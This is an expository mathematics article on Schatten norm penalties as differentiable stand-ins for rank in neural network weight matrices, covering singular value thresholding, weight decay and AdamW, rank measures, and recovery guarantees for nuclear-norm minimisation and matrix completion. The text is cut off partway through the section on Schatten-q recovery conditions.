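# Schatten norm penalties on neural network weights as a substitute for penalising rank

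## What are rank, singular values and Schatten norms?

A Schatten norm penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective that pushes the network's weight matrices towards low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on, and a low-rank matrix takes less memory to store and less computation to multiply by. Rank is a poor training objective, so researchers instead penalise a function of the matrix's singular values that is easier to optimise, usually their sum (the nuclear norm) or a sum of their powers. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, can have a similar effect when a network multiplies matrices together, even if nobody intended to penalise rank.

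### Weight matrices and their singular values

A layer of a neural network takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights form the layer's weight matrix W, which has m rows and n columns. The simplest kind of network multiplies its input by one such matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

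Any matrix W factors as W = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns v₁, v₂, ... of V are perpendicular directions of unit length in the input space, the columns u₁, u₂, ... of U are the same sort of thing in the output space, and S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... ≥ 0. Written as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Multiplying an input x by W takes the component of x along v₁, scales it by σ₁ and redirects it along u₁. It does the same for every other pair of singular vectors, using that pair's singular value, and adds up the results. W turns the unit sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.

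The rank r is the number of nonzero singular values. The matrix multiplies any part of the input perpendicular to v₁, ..., vᵣ by zero, so the output of a matrix with 1,000 columns and rank 10 depends on only ten numbers computed from the input.

Low rank also saves memory and computation, because an m by n matrix W of rank r is a product of two thin factors, one m by r and the other r by n. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that replacing W with these factors cuts both the parameter count and the number of multiplications per input vector from mn to r(m+n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 256, that is about 2.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The factors are smaller than W only when r(m+n) < mn, which for a square matrix means a rank below half its width. A matrix of the same size with rank 3,000 would take more memory as two factors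 than as a single matrix.

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known uses of low-rank matrices. LoRA, a method for adapting a trained model to a new task, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction to them. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has low-rank factors built into part of its attention layers.

The matrix W doesn't have to be exactly low-rank for this to work. The best rank-r approximation to W keeps the r largest singular values and sets the rest to zero, a classical result usually credited to Eckart and Young. The squared error, summed over all entries, is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. So in practice we want a matrix whose singular values are mostly negligible.

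### The Schatten family

Take a number q > 0 and add up the q-th powers of the singular values:

σ₁^q + σ₂^q + ...

This sum is the Schatten-q penalty. Its 1/q-th power is the Schatten-q norm when q is at least 1. Three members of the family are common enough to have names of their own, which the survey *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) lists as Schatten 1, 2 and ∞:

- The nuclear norm (q = 1) is the sum of the singular values.
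- The Frobenius norm (q = 2) is the square root of the sum of their squares. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, so one can compute it without finding any singular values.
- The spectral norm (the limit as q grows without bound) is the largest singular value, σ₁.

For a matrix of rank r they satisfy a chain of inequalities, which Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2008), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, set out:

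spectral ≤ Frobenius ≤ nuclear ≤ √r × Frobenius ≤ r × spectral.

Comparing the third term with the last shows that the rank is at least the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm, so the nuclear norm is a lower bound on the rank among matrices with spectral norm at most 1. It is also the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank on that set. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. This is the usual argument for using the nuclear norm in place of rank.

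When q is below 1, the Schatten formula does not define a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, take q = 1/2 and the 2 by 2 matrices A = diag(1, 0) and B = diag(0, 1). Each has one singular value of 1, so the formula gives 1 for each. Their sum is the identity matrix, which has two singular values of 1, so the formula gives (1 + 1)² = 4, while the triangle inequality allows at most 1 + 1 = 2. The formula still satisfies a weaker inequality, in which the upper bound is multiplied by a constant (2 when q = 1/2), and is therefore called a quasi-norm.

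The Schatten-1/2 penalty is not convex, as the same pair shows. The midpoint of A and B has two singular values of 1/2, so its penalty is 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41, while A and B each have a penalty of 1. Because the square root is concave, spreading a fixed total over more singular values increases the penalty. This is what one would want from a rank penalty, but it also makes the penalty non-convex.

The plain sum, without the 1/q-th power, satisfies the triangle inequality. This follows from a result that Yue and So (2012) proved in *A Perturbation Inequality for the Schatten p–Quasi–Norm*. For q between 0 and 1, the absolute differences between the q-th powers of two matrices' corresponding singular values add up to at most the Schatten-q penalty of the matrices' difference. An earlier published proof of this result had a gap. The sum still isn't a norm, because doubling the matrix multiplies the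 sum by 2^q instead of 2.

Small values of q are useful because the penalty tends to the rank as q falls towards 0. Any positive number raised to the power q tends to 1, while 0 raised to any positive power is 0, so in the limit each nonzero singular value contributes 1 and each zero contributes nothing. The penalty may only be close to the rank when q is very small. A singular value of one millionth adds 1 to the rank, but it adds only about 0.25 to the penalty at q = 0.1 and about 0.87 at q = 0.01.

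### Why not penalise rank itself?

The 2 by 2 matrix whose entries all equal 1 has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1. Changing one entry to 1.000001 raises the rank to 2, although the smaller singular value is still only about 0.0000005. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call the rank ill-posed for this reason. A small enough perturbation can raise the rank but never lower it, which is a problem for neural network training because it constantly perturbs the weights.

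Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. A randomly initialised matrix has full rank with probability 1, and so do all the matrices near it, so the gradient of the rank is zero there. Adding λ × rank to the loss would therefore leave the gradient unchanged, whatever the penalty strength λ. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli describe the same problem with integer-valued objectives in signal processing, where neither gradient descent nor Newton's method can minimise a rank.

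Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a given set of linear equations is NP-hard. No known algorithm, including search without gradients, solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Recht and colleagues prove NP-hardness using the special case of diagonal matrices, where the rank is the number of nonzero entries. In that case the problem becomes finding the sparsest solution to a system of linear equations, which was already known to be NP-hard. The difficulty depends on the constraints, since a single singular value decomposition gives the best rank-r approximation to a fully known matrix.

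Unlike rank, a Schatten penalty with q below 1 is continuous, but Yue and So note that minimising it under linear constraints is also NP-hard in general. Its slope with respect to a singular value σ is qσ^(q−1), which grows without limit as σ approaches 0. *Tractable and Scalable Schatten Quasi-Norm Approximations for Rank Minimization* (2018) lists this among the obstacles for algorithms. It also notes that existing methods had to decompose the matrix at every iteration, which took computation proportional to n²m for an m by n matrix with m > n. Of the penalties with q at most 1, only the nuclear norm is convex.

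### Weight decay and AdamW

Most networks already train with a penalty on the singular values, though few people think of it that way. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take as the original, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − λ at each step and then applies the usual gradient update with learning rate α. For plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) this is the same as having no decay and adding a penalty to the loss:

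loss + (λ′/2) × (sum of squared weights), with λ′ = λ/α.

The penalty's gradient is λ′ times the weight, so a step of size α subtracts αλ′ = λ times the weight. The sum of squared weights in one matrix is its squared Frobenius norm, so plain weight decay is a Schatten-2 penalty. On a single matrix, the decay step shrinks all the singular values by the same factor and sets none of them to zero, so any effect on rank has to come from something else.

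Large networks mostly train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average m̂ of each weight's gradient and another, v̂, of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient as well, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's fix, takes the decay out of the loss and applies it separately ("decoupled"). Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the two updates to a weight θ as

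θ′ = θ − γ m̂/(√v̂ + ε), and then θ_new = θ′ − γλθ,

where γ is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They describe λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining language models. At 0.0004, the learning rate they list for their OLMo-2 models, one decay step with that λ removes 0.004% of each weight, which sounds like nothing until one remembers how many thousands of steps there are. (Loshchilov and Hutter's λ is not multiplied by the learning rate, so values of λ from different papers often don't compare directly.)

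Theorems about Frobenius penalties don't automatically apply to AdamW, because its weight decay is decoupled. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no strength of squared penalty reproduces decoupled decay for adaptive optimisers like Adam. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) adds that the two also differ even for gradient descent with momentum. If Adam's rescaling were fixed, AdamW would correspond to a penalty in which each squared weight has its own multiplier. Such a penalty depends on the individual entries of the matrix, not only on its singular values.

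### Measuring the rank of trained matrices

After training, almost no singular value is exactly zero. Balzano and colleagues describe the low-rank structure in trained networks as approximate, and a literal count would nearly always return full rank. One can count the singular values above some cutoff, but then the answer depends on the cutoff. Experimenters mostly use one of these measures instead:

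- Effective rank, from Roy and Vetterli. Divide the singular values by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution p₁, p₂, ..., and take the exponential of its entropy: exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). It equals the true rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and otherwise falls below it.
- Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It also lies between 1 and the rank and, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, it varies continuously with the matrix.
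- Pseudo-rank, from Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. Count how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach 95% of the sum of them all, and divide by the total number of singular values. The result is a fraction, not a count.

All of them ignore overall scale. Halving every entry of a matrix halves its nuclear norm and leaves these three numbers where they were.

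These measures can give very different values for the same matrix. Take a 100 by 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. Its rank is 100. The singular values sum to 109, and at least 95 of them are needed to reach 95% of that sum, so the pseudo-rank is 95/100 = 0.95. The effective rank is about 88. The stable rank is (100 + 99)/100 = 1.99. The table lists this matrix between two others of the same size.

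| Singular values | Rank | Pseudo-rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 100 | 100 |
| One of 10, 99 of 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 88.2 | 1.99 |
| One of 10, 99 of 0.01 | 100 | 0.46 | 2.05 | 1.0001 |

Pseudo-rank is the same for the first two rows. Stable rank is nearly the same for the last two, although the last matrix is rank one for most practical purposes and the middle one isn't close. Deleting a column can also raise the stable rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba show with a family of matrices that includes the middle row. Deleting the column that carries the singular value of 10 from that matrix lowers the true rank from 100 to 99 but raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 99.

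The effective rank of 88 is a better guide than the stable rank for compressing the middle matrix. Two factors of rank 88 would hold 17,600 numbers, more than the original 10,000, so factoring the matrix this way would not compress it. Keeping only two directions, as the stable rank suggests, would discard 98/199, or about half, of the squared Frobenius norm. Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank over stable rank for much the same reason. They found that their language models tolerated truncation down to the effective rank but degraded sharply below it.

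## What does each penalty do to the singular values of a single matrix?

The penalties are easiest to compare on a problem with no network in it. Take a fixed target matrix M and look for the matrix X that minimises

‖M − X‖² + λ(σ₁(X)^q + σ₂(X)^q + ...),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Every threshold below belongs to this objective. Many papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared distance, so double their λ before using it in the formulas here.

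This problem arises when a single linear layer trains with squared error on whitened inputs, meaning inputs whose second-moment matrix is the identity. The loss is then the squared distance from the layer's weight matrix to a fixed matrix, plus a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues use this case to show what weight decay does to one matrix.

### One small problem per singular value

Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ... for the singular values of M and x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ ... for those of X. Expanding the square gives

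‖M − X‖² = ‖M‖² − 2⟨M, X⟩ + ‖X‖²,

where ⟨M, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The first term is fixed, and the last depends only on the singular values of X, as does the penalty. The singular vectors of X therefore matter only through ⟨M, X⟩, which should be as large as possible. Von Neumann's trace inequality gives the limit:

⟨M, X⟩ ≤ s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + ...,

with equality when M and X have the same singular vectors. So the best X takes its singular vectors from M, and what remains is to minimise the sum of

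(sᵢ − xᵢ)² + λxᵢ^q

over all i. Each term contains one unknown, so we can minimise the terms separately.

The inequality pairs the largest singular value of M with the largest of X, so we need to check that the separate solutions come out in the right order. Suppose M has singular values s and t, with s larger than t, and the best values for them are x and y. If x were smaller than y, swapping them would leave the total penalty unchanged and reduce the total squared distance, so x and y could not both have been the best values. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Singular Value Thresholding*, prove this for any penalty function that is bounded below, and point out that earlier papers on non-convex penalties had assumed it.

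Treating each singular value separately works only if they all have the same penalty function. Lu and colleagues give a counterexample with a weighted nuclear norm, using a 2 by 2 matrix with singular values of about 0.535 and 0.399. The objective is half the squared distance from this matrix plus a penalty that weights the larger singular value by 0.5 and the smaller by 0.25. Treating the two values separately gives 0.035 and 0.149, which reverses their order. The resulting matrix has an objective of 0.2393, but they give another matrix with a lower objective of 0.2262.

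### The squared Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm

For q = 2, setting the derivative of (s − x)² + λx² to zero gives

x = s/(1 + λ).

Every singular value shrinks by the same factor, as in a single step of weight decay, so the rank stays the same however large λ is. Kobayashi and colleagues obtain this result for their single linear layer.

For q = 1, the derivative at a positive x is −2(s − x) + λ, which is zero at x = s − λ/2. If s is at most λ/2, the derivative is positive at every positive x and the minimum is at zero. Hence

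x = max(s − λ/2, 0).

This rule, called soft thresholding, subtracts λ/2 from every singular value of M and sets any negative result to zero, so the rank of X is the number of singular values of M above λ/2. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, prove that it solves the matrix problem. They also note that one need only compute the singular values above the threshold, which saves work when there are few.

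The two penalties act differently because their slopes at zero differ. As x increases from zero, the squared distance (x − s)² initially falls at a rate of 2s. The squared Frobenius penalty has zero slope there, so a small increase in x lowers the objective whenever s is positive. The nuclear norm penalty has slope λ, so a small increase lowers the objective only if 2s exceeds λ.

The gradients with respect to the whole matrix show the same thing. The gradient of ½‖X‖² is X itself, so a small gradient descent step shrinks every singular value by the same fraction. For a full-rank matrix X = USVᵀ, the gradient of the nuclear norm is the polar factor UVᵀ, which has the singular vectors of X but singular values all equal to 1. A small step against this gradient therefore subtracts the same amount from each singular value of X.

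### Penalties with q below 1

When q is between 0 and 1, the slope of λx^q is infinite at zero. Zero is therefore always a local minimum of

φ(x) = (s − x)² + λx^q,

and the question is whether φ has a lower minimum somewhere else.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use the derivatives of φ to find its minimiser. The second derivative rises steadily from −∞ near zero towards 2 for large x, so it changes sign once. The first derivative therefore falls and then rises, crossing zero at most twice. If it never goes below zero, φ increases throughout and the minimiser is x = 0. Otherwise, φ rises from x = 0 to a local maximum, falls to a local minimum and then rises again. The minimiser is then whichever of x = 0 and the local minimum gives the smaller φ.

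At the threshold the two are equally good, which gives two equations:

2(s − x) = λqx^(q−1) and s² = (s − x)² + λx^q.

The second simplifies to λx^(q−1) = 2s − x. Substituting this into the first gives s = x(2 − q)/(2(1 − q)), and putting that back yields the height of the jump,

x = (λ(1 − q))^(1/(2−q)),

and the threshold,

s = (1 − q/2) λ^(1/(2−q)) (1 − q)^((q−1)/(2−q)).

A singular value of M below the threshold becomes zero. One just above the threshold shrinks to near the jump height, whereas the nuclear norm would shrink it to near zero. The jump height is (1 − q)/(1 − q/2) times the threshold for every λ. This ratio is exactly one half for q = 2/3 and tends to 1 as q tends to 0.

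| Penalty, with λ = 1 | Threshold | Solution just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| q = 2/3 | 0.877 | 0.439 |
| q = 1/2 | 0.945 | 0.630 |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the limit as q tends to 0, but one can also derive it directly. With a penalty of λ for each nonzero singular value, keeping a value s unchanged adds λ to the objective, while setting it to zero adds s². So the solution, called hard thresholding, keeps every singular value above √λ unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

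There is usually no neat formula for the values that survive when q is between 0 and 1. According to Wen, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery*, only q = 1/2 and q = 2/3 have a closed form. Lu and colleagues use a simple iteration instead. For the objective here, it starts at x = s and repeatedly replaces x with

s − (λq/2)x^(q−1).

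If x becomes negative, the answer is zero. If the iteration converges to a positive value, one still has to compare φ at that value with φ(0).

With q = 2/3 and λ = 1, the iteration from s = 1.2 gives 0.886, 0.853, 0.849 and then 0.848, where φ is about 1.02, compared with 1.44 at zero, so the singular value stays nonzero. From s = 0.7 it gives 0.325, 0.215, 0.144, 0.063 and then a negative number, so the singular value is set to zero. The final comparison with φ at zero matters for s = 0.8. The iteration settles at a local minimum near 0.30, but φ is about 0.70 there and only 0.64 at zero, so this singular value is also set to zero.

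### When is the minimiser unique?

For q ≥ 1, the objective is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser. For q below 1, a singular value of M exactly at the threshold has two equally good solutions, zero and the jump height. Kamber and Parhi prove that the minimising matrix is unique if no singular value of M equals the threshold.

If M has repeated singular values, it has more than one singular value decomposition. Every decomposition still gives the same X, because equal singular values of M lead to equal singular values of X.

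The exceptional targets form a set of measure zero, so a matrix drawn at random from any continuous distribution avoids them with probability 1. A matrix M with a singular value equal to C satisfies det(MᵀM − C²I) = 0, which is a nontrivial polynomial equation in the entries of M, and the solutions of such an equation have measure zero. Kamber and Parhi state the theorem for q = 2/L, the exponents that come from weight decay on a product of L matrices, but the argument for a single value uses only that q lies between 0 and 1. *Reduced Rank Vector Generalized Linear Models for Feature Extraction* (2010) gives an earlier, more general version, in which the solution is unique if the thresholding rule is continuous at every singular value of the target.

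A unique solution can still be very sensitive to the target M. With q = 2/3 and λ = 1, raising a singular value of M from 0.87 to 0.88 raises the corresponding singular value of the solution from 0 to about 0.44. With soft thresholding, a singular value of the solution never changes by more than the corresponding singular value of M does.

### A worked example

Let M have singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and let λ = 1.

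| Penalty | 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Rank of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 4 |
| q = 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| q = 2/3 | 2.76 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rank | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Going down the table, the penalties remove more of the small singular values and shrink the large ones less.

A singular value that isn't set to zero shrinks by (λq/2)x^(q−1), where x is its size after shrinking. This reduction grows in proportion to x at q = 2 and is always λ/2 at q = 1. When q is below 1, the reduction decreases as x grows, so large values shrink less. With q = 2/3 and λ = 1, a singular value of 100 shrinks by only about 0.07. Wen and colleagues call the constant reduction at q = 1 the bias problem of soft thresholding. Removing a singular value of 0.7 with the nuclear norm also takes at least 0.7 off every larger one.

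Whether the claim about small values holds depends on λ. The derivative of the logarithm of Kamber and Parhi's threshold with respect to q is log(λ(1 − q))/(2 − q)². For λ ≤ 1 this is negative for every q between 0 and 1, so a smaller q always means a higher threshold. For λ > 1 the threshold is highest at an intermediate value, q = 1 − 1/λ.

At λ = 5.5, for example, the threshold for q = 2/3 is about 3.15, and the penalty removes all four singular values. The nuclear norm reduces the largest from 3 to 0.25 and removes the others. The rank penalty has a threshold of only 2.35 and leaves the largest unchanged. Kamber and Parhi also give the λ beyond which the whole solution is zero. In this example, it is about 5.15 for q = 2/3, 6 for the nuclear norm and 9 for the rank penalty. The squared Frobenius penalty does not make the solution zero at any λ.

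Lowering q increases x^q when the singular value x is between 0 and 1 and decreases it when x is above 1, so the order of the penalties changes at x = 1. Whether a singular value counts as small therefore depends on the units of M, and the same λ does not give equally strong penalties at different q.

The comparison is fairer when all the penalties have the same threshold, which is how Wen and colleagues plot them. In the next table, λ is chosen separately for each penalty so that the threshold is always 1.

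| Penalty | λ | 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 2/3 | 1.19 | 2.72 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

All three solutions now have rank 2, and the penalties differ only in how much they shrink the singular values they keep. I think this comparison better shows the benefit of lowering q, which is that X stays closer to M at the same rank.

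Wen and colleagues warn that non-convex penalties often improve little on the nuclear norm if the underlying matrix is only roughly low-rank or the data are noisy. Optimisation with these penalties also tends to converge more slowly, and its results depend on the starting point.

### In what sense is the nuclear norm the best convex substitute for rank?

Among matrices with spectral norm at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. Recht and colleagues credit the theorem to earlier work that proved it by convex duality. A short argument using coin flips also proves it.

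On the set of matrices with spectral norm at most 1, any convex function f that never exceeds the rank also never exceeds the nuclear norm. Suppose X is in this set, with singular values x₁, x₂, ... and corresponding singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. We can build a random matrix by summing the terms uᵢvᵢᵀ, including each one independently with probability xᵢ. Its spectral norm is at most 1, its average is X, and its average rank is x₁ + x₂ + ..., the nuclear norm of X. Because f is convex, f(X) is at most the average of f over these random matrices, which is at most their average rank, and so at most the nuclear norm of X.

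Cai and colleagues mention that the matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 are exactly the weighted averages of rank-one matrices with spectral norm at most 1. The corners of the nuclear norm ball are therefore rank-one matrices, which is one way to picture why minimising over the ball tends to give low rank.

The nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank on the set of matrices with spectral norm at most 1. If the bound is R instead of 1, the envelope is the nuclear norm divided by R. Without a bound, the envelope is the constant 0, because a convex function that is bounded above everywhere must be constant and the zero matrix has rank 0.

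The nuclear norm bound can be far below the rank, even though it is the tightest convex lower bound. In the worked example, M has rank 4 and spectral norm 3, so with R = 3 the bound is 5.3/3 ≈ 1.77. The sum of (σ/3)^(2/3) is closer, at about 2.18, and also never exceeds the rank for matrices with spectral norm at most 3, but it is not convex.

The gap also affects the solution. With λ = 1, the rank penalty keeps two singular values. Replacing the rank with its envelope gives a penalty of one third of the nuclear norm. This subtracts only 1/6 from each singular value, leaving 2.83, 1.03, 0.53 and 0.23, so the solution has full rank. In practice, people use a larger λ with the nuclear norm, but the theorem does not give the value of that λ.

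### Why a spectral norm penalty does not favour low rank

A penalty on the largest singular value alone behaves very differently. Minimise ‖M − X‖² + λσ₁(X). The reduction to singular values still works, since it applies to any norm that depends only on them, as *New Perspectives on k-Support and Cluster Norms* (2015) notes. Once the largest singular value of X has some size c, the other singular values can be anything up to c at no extra penalty. The best choice is to leave every sᵢ below c alone and cut the rest down to c:

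xᵢ = min(sᵢ, c).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero shows that the total amount cut off is λ/2.

With λ = 1, the singular values 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 become 2.5, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. With λ = 6, they become 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.4. This spectrum is flatter than that of M, with the stable rank rising from 1.23 to 3.40 and the effective rank from 3.07 to 3.93. The rank stays at 4 until λ reaches 10.6, twice the nuclear norm of M, when all the singular values reach zero together.

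In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) penalise the squared spectral norm of each layer in a network. They wanted to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, not to lower its rank. The gradient of ½σ₁² is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so the penalty acts only on the top singular direction. They see this as an advantage over weight decay, which shrinks the matrix in every direction and may lose information about the input. In the problem above, the squared penalty never sets a nonzero singular value to zero, however large λ is.

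Spectral normalisation, a related technique, divides a matrix by its largest singular value. This scales all the singular values by the same factor, so the rank does not change. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) point out in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* that the stable rank does not change either. Their method lowers the stable rank to a chosen value by shrinking the other singular values relative to the largest. For example, one version lowers the stable rank of the 3 by 3 identity matrix to 2 by keeping one singular value at 1 and reducing the other two to about 0.71. The result is closer to the identity than the matrix obtained by setting one singular value to zero, but its rank is still 3.

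## When does minimising a Schatten penalty provably return the lowest-rank matrix?

So far the target matrix was fully known. Now suppose that we know an m by n matrix X₀ of rank r only through N linear measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. Write A(X) for the list of N numbers that these measurements give for a matrix X, and b = A(X₀) for the observed values. If N is less than mn, infinitely many matrices fit b. The question is when X₀ is the solution of

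minimise σ₁(X)^q + σ₂(X)^q + ... subject to A(X) = b.

The constrained problem is the limit, as λ falls to zero, of minimising ‖A(X) − b‖² + λ(σ₁(X)^q + σ₂(X)^q + ...). When λ is above zero, the solution usually differs from X₀, even when b determines X₀, because the penalty shrinks the solution, just as soft thresholding shrinks a matrix whose entries are all known.

### Restricted isometry

Recht and colleagues gave the first general answer for the nuclear norm (q = 1). Their condition is that A roughly preserves the size of every low-rank matrix. The restricted isometry constant δᵣ is the smallest number for which

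(1 − δᵣ)‖X‖ ≤ ‖A(X)‖ ≤ (1 + δᵣ)‖X‖

holds for every X of rank at most r, where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm and ‖A(X)‖ is the ordinary length of the list A(X).

If δ₂ᵣ < 1, then X₀ is the only matrix of rank at most r that fits the measurements. The difference between two such matrices has rank at most 2r and A maps it to zero, so by the lower bound it must be the zero matrix. The rank problem is still not easy to solve directly. But under the stronger condition δ₅ᵣ < 1/10, the main theorem guarantees that the minimiser of the nuclear norm is exactly X₀, so solving a convex problem also solves the rank problem.

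Unfortunately, checking the condition for a given A is at least as hard as minimising the rank. Recht and colleagues therefore turn to random measurements. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N, or random signs times 1/√N, then δᵣ is below any chosen δ with overwhelming probability once

N ≥ c₀ r(m + n) log(mn),

where c₀ depends only on δ. (Using the theorem means asking this of δ₅ᵣ, which only changes the constant.) A matrix of rank r has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom, so the count is about a logarithm above the least one could hope for. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10, there are 19,900 degrees of freedom among a million entries, and r(m + n) log(mn) is about 276,000 before multiplying by c₀.

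Later work tightened both parts. *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (2010) removes the logarithm, showing that a constant number of noisy measurements per degree of freedom is enough. *An Optimal Condition of Robust Low-rank Matrices Recovery* (2020) proves that δᵣ < 1/3 suffices and that the threshold is sharp. Many papers square the norms in the definition of δᵣ, which can raise a constant of 0.1 to as much as 0.21, so thresholds from different papers need converting before comparison.

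### Why the nuclear norm works

Let X* be the minimiser and R = X* − X₀ the error. X* and X₀ both fit the measurements, so A(R) = 0, and we must prove that R = 0.

Recht and colleagues split R into R₀ + R_c. The matrix R₀ has rank at most 2r, while the rows and columns of R_c are perpendicular to those of X₀. Nuclear norms add up for matrices that are perpendicular in this way, so, writing ‖·‖⁎ for the nuclear norm,

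‖X₀‖⁎ ≥ ‖X₀ + R‖⁎ ≥ ‖X₀ + R_c‖⁎ − ‖R₀‖⁎ = ‖X₀‖⁎ + ‖R_c‖⁎ − ‖R₀‖⁎.

Hence ‖R_c‖⁎ ≤ ‖R₀‖⁎, so the error can't be spread over many directions unless it is also large in a few. Only this step uses the fact that X* minimises the nuclear norm.

Next, sort the singular values of R_c and cut it into blocks R₁, R₂, ... of rank at most 3r. Each singular value in a block is at most the average of those in the block before, so the Frobenius norms of R₂, R₃, ... add up to at most

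‖R_c‖⁎/√(3r) ≤ ‖R₀‖⁎/√(3r) ≤ √(2/3) ‖R₀‖.

The remaining part, R₀ + R₁, has rank at most 5r, and its Frobenius norm is at least that of R₀. Restricted isometry then gives

0 = ‖A(R)‖ ≥ [(1 − δ₅ᵣ) − √(2/3)(1 + δ₃ᵣ)] ‖R₀‖.

When both constants are 1/10, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.898, which is slightly positive, and smaller constants make it larger. So R₀ = 0, and therefore R_c = 0.

### Filling in missing entries

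In matrix completion, each measurement is a single entry of the matrix. The standard example is a table of film ratings in which most users have rated only a few films. Restricted isometry fails here unless we observe every entry, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one, and the measurement map A sends it to zero.

Some low-rank matrices really are hopeless. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, give the example of a matrix with a 1 in the top-right corner and zeros elsewhere. Someone who sees a random 90% of its entries will see nothing but zeros 10% of the time. The trouble is that its singular vectors are concentrated on one coordinate. For an r-dimensional subspace U of n-dimensional space, Candès and Recht measure this concentration by the coherence

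μ(U) = (n/r) × the largest value of ‖P_U eᵢ‖² over i,

where P_U projects onto U and eᵢ is the i-th coordinate vector. It ranges from 1, when U is spread evenly over the coordinates, to n/r, when U contains a coordinate vector. Their theorem asks for low coherence of both the row space and the column space, and for a bound on the entries of the polar factor of X₀.

Neither condition involves the singular values. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, attribute this to the geometry of the nuclear norm, whose gradient depends only on the singular vectors. Without noise, a matrix with singular values of 1,000 and 0.001 is as easy to complete as one with the same singular vectors and two equal singular values.

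Candès and Recht prove that, for an n by n matrix X₀ with low coherence and rank r up to about n^0.2, minimising the nuclear norm recovers X₀ with high probability from about n^1.2 r log n entries at random positions. Candès and Tao reduce this to about nr log⁶ n under a slightly different condition, strong incoherence. They also show that no method can succeed with fewer than about nr log n entries. Even at rank one, a method needs at least one entry from every row, and random sampling takes about n log n draws to cover every row. Recht (2009) later shortened the proof in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* and reduced the sufficient number of entries to log² n times the number of parameters.

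These bounds describe growth rates and are a poor guide to actual sample sizes. If the constant in the log⁶ n bound were 1, the bound for a rank-one matrix with a million rows and columns would be almost seven times the number of entries in the matrix.

### What is gained when q is below 1

For any q between 0 and 1, there is an exact condition. Minimising the Schatten-q penalty recovers every matrix of rank at most r if and only if every nonzero Z with A(Z) = 0 satisfies

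σ₁(Z)^q + ... + σᵣ(Z)^q < σᵣ₊₁(Z)^q + σᵣ₊₂(Z)^q + ...

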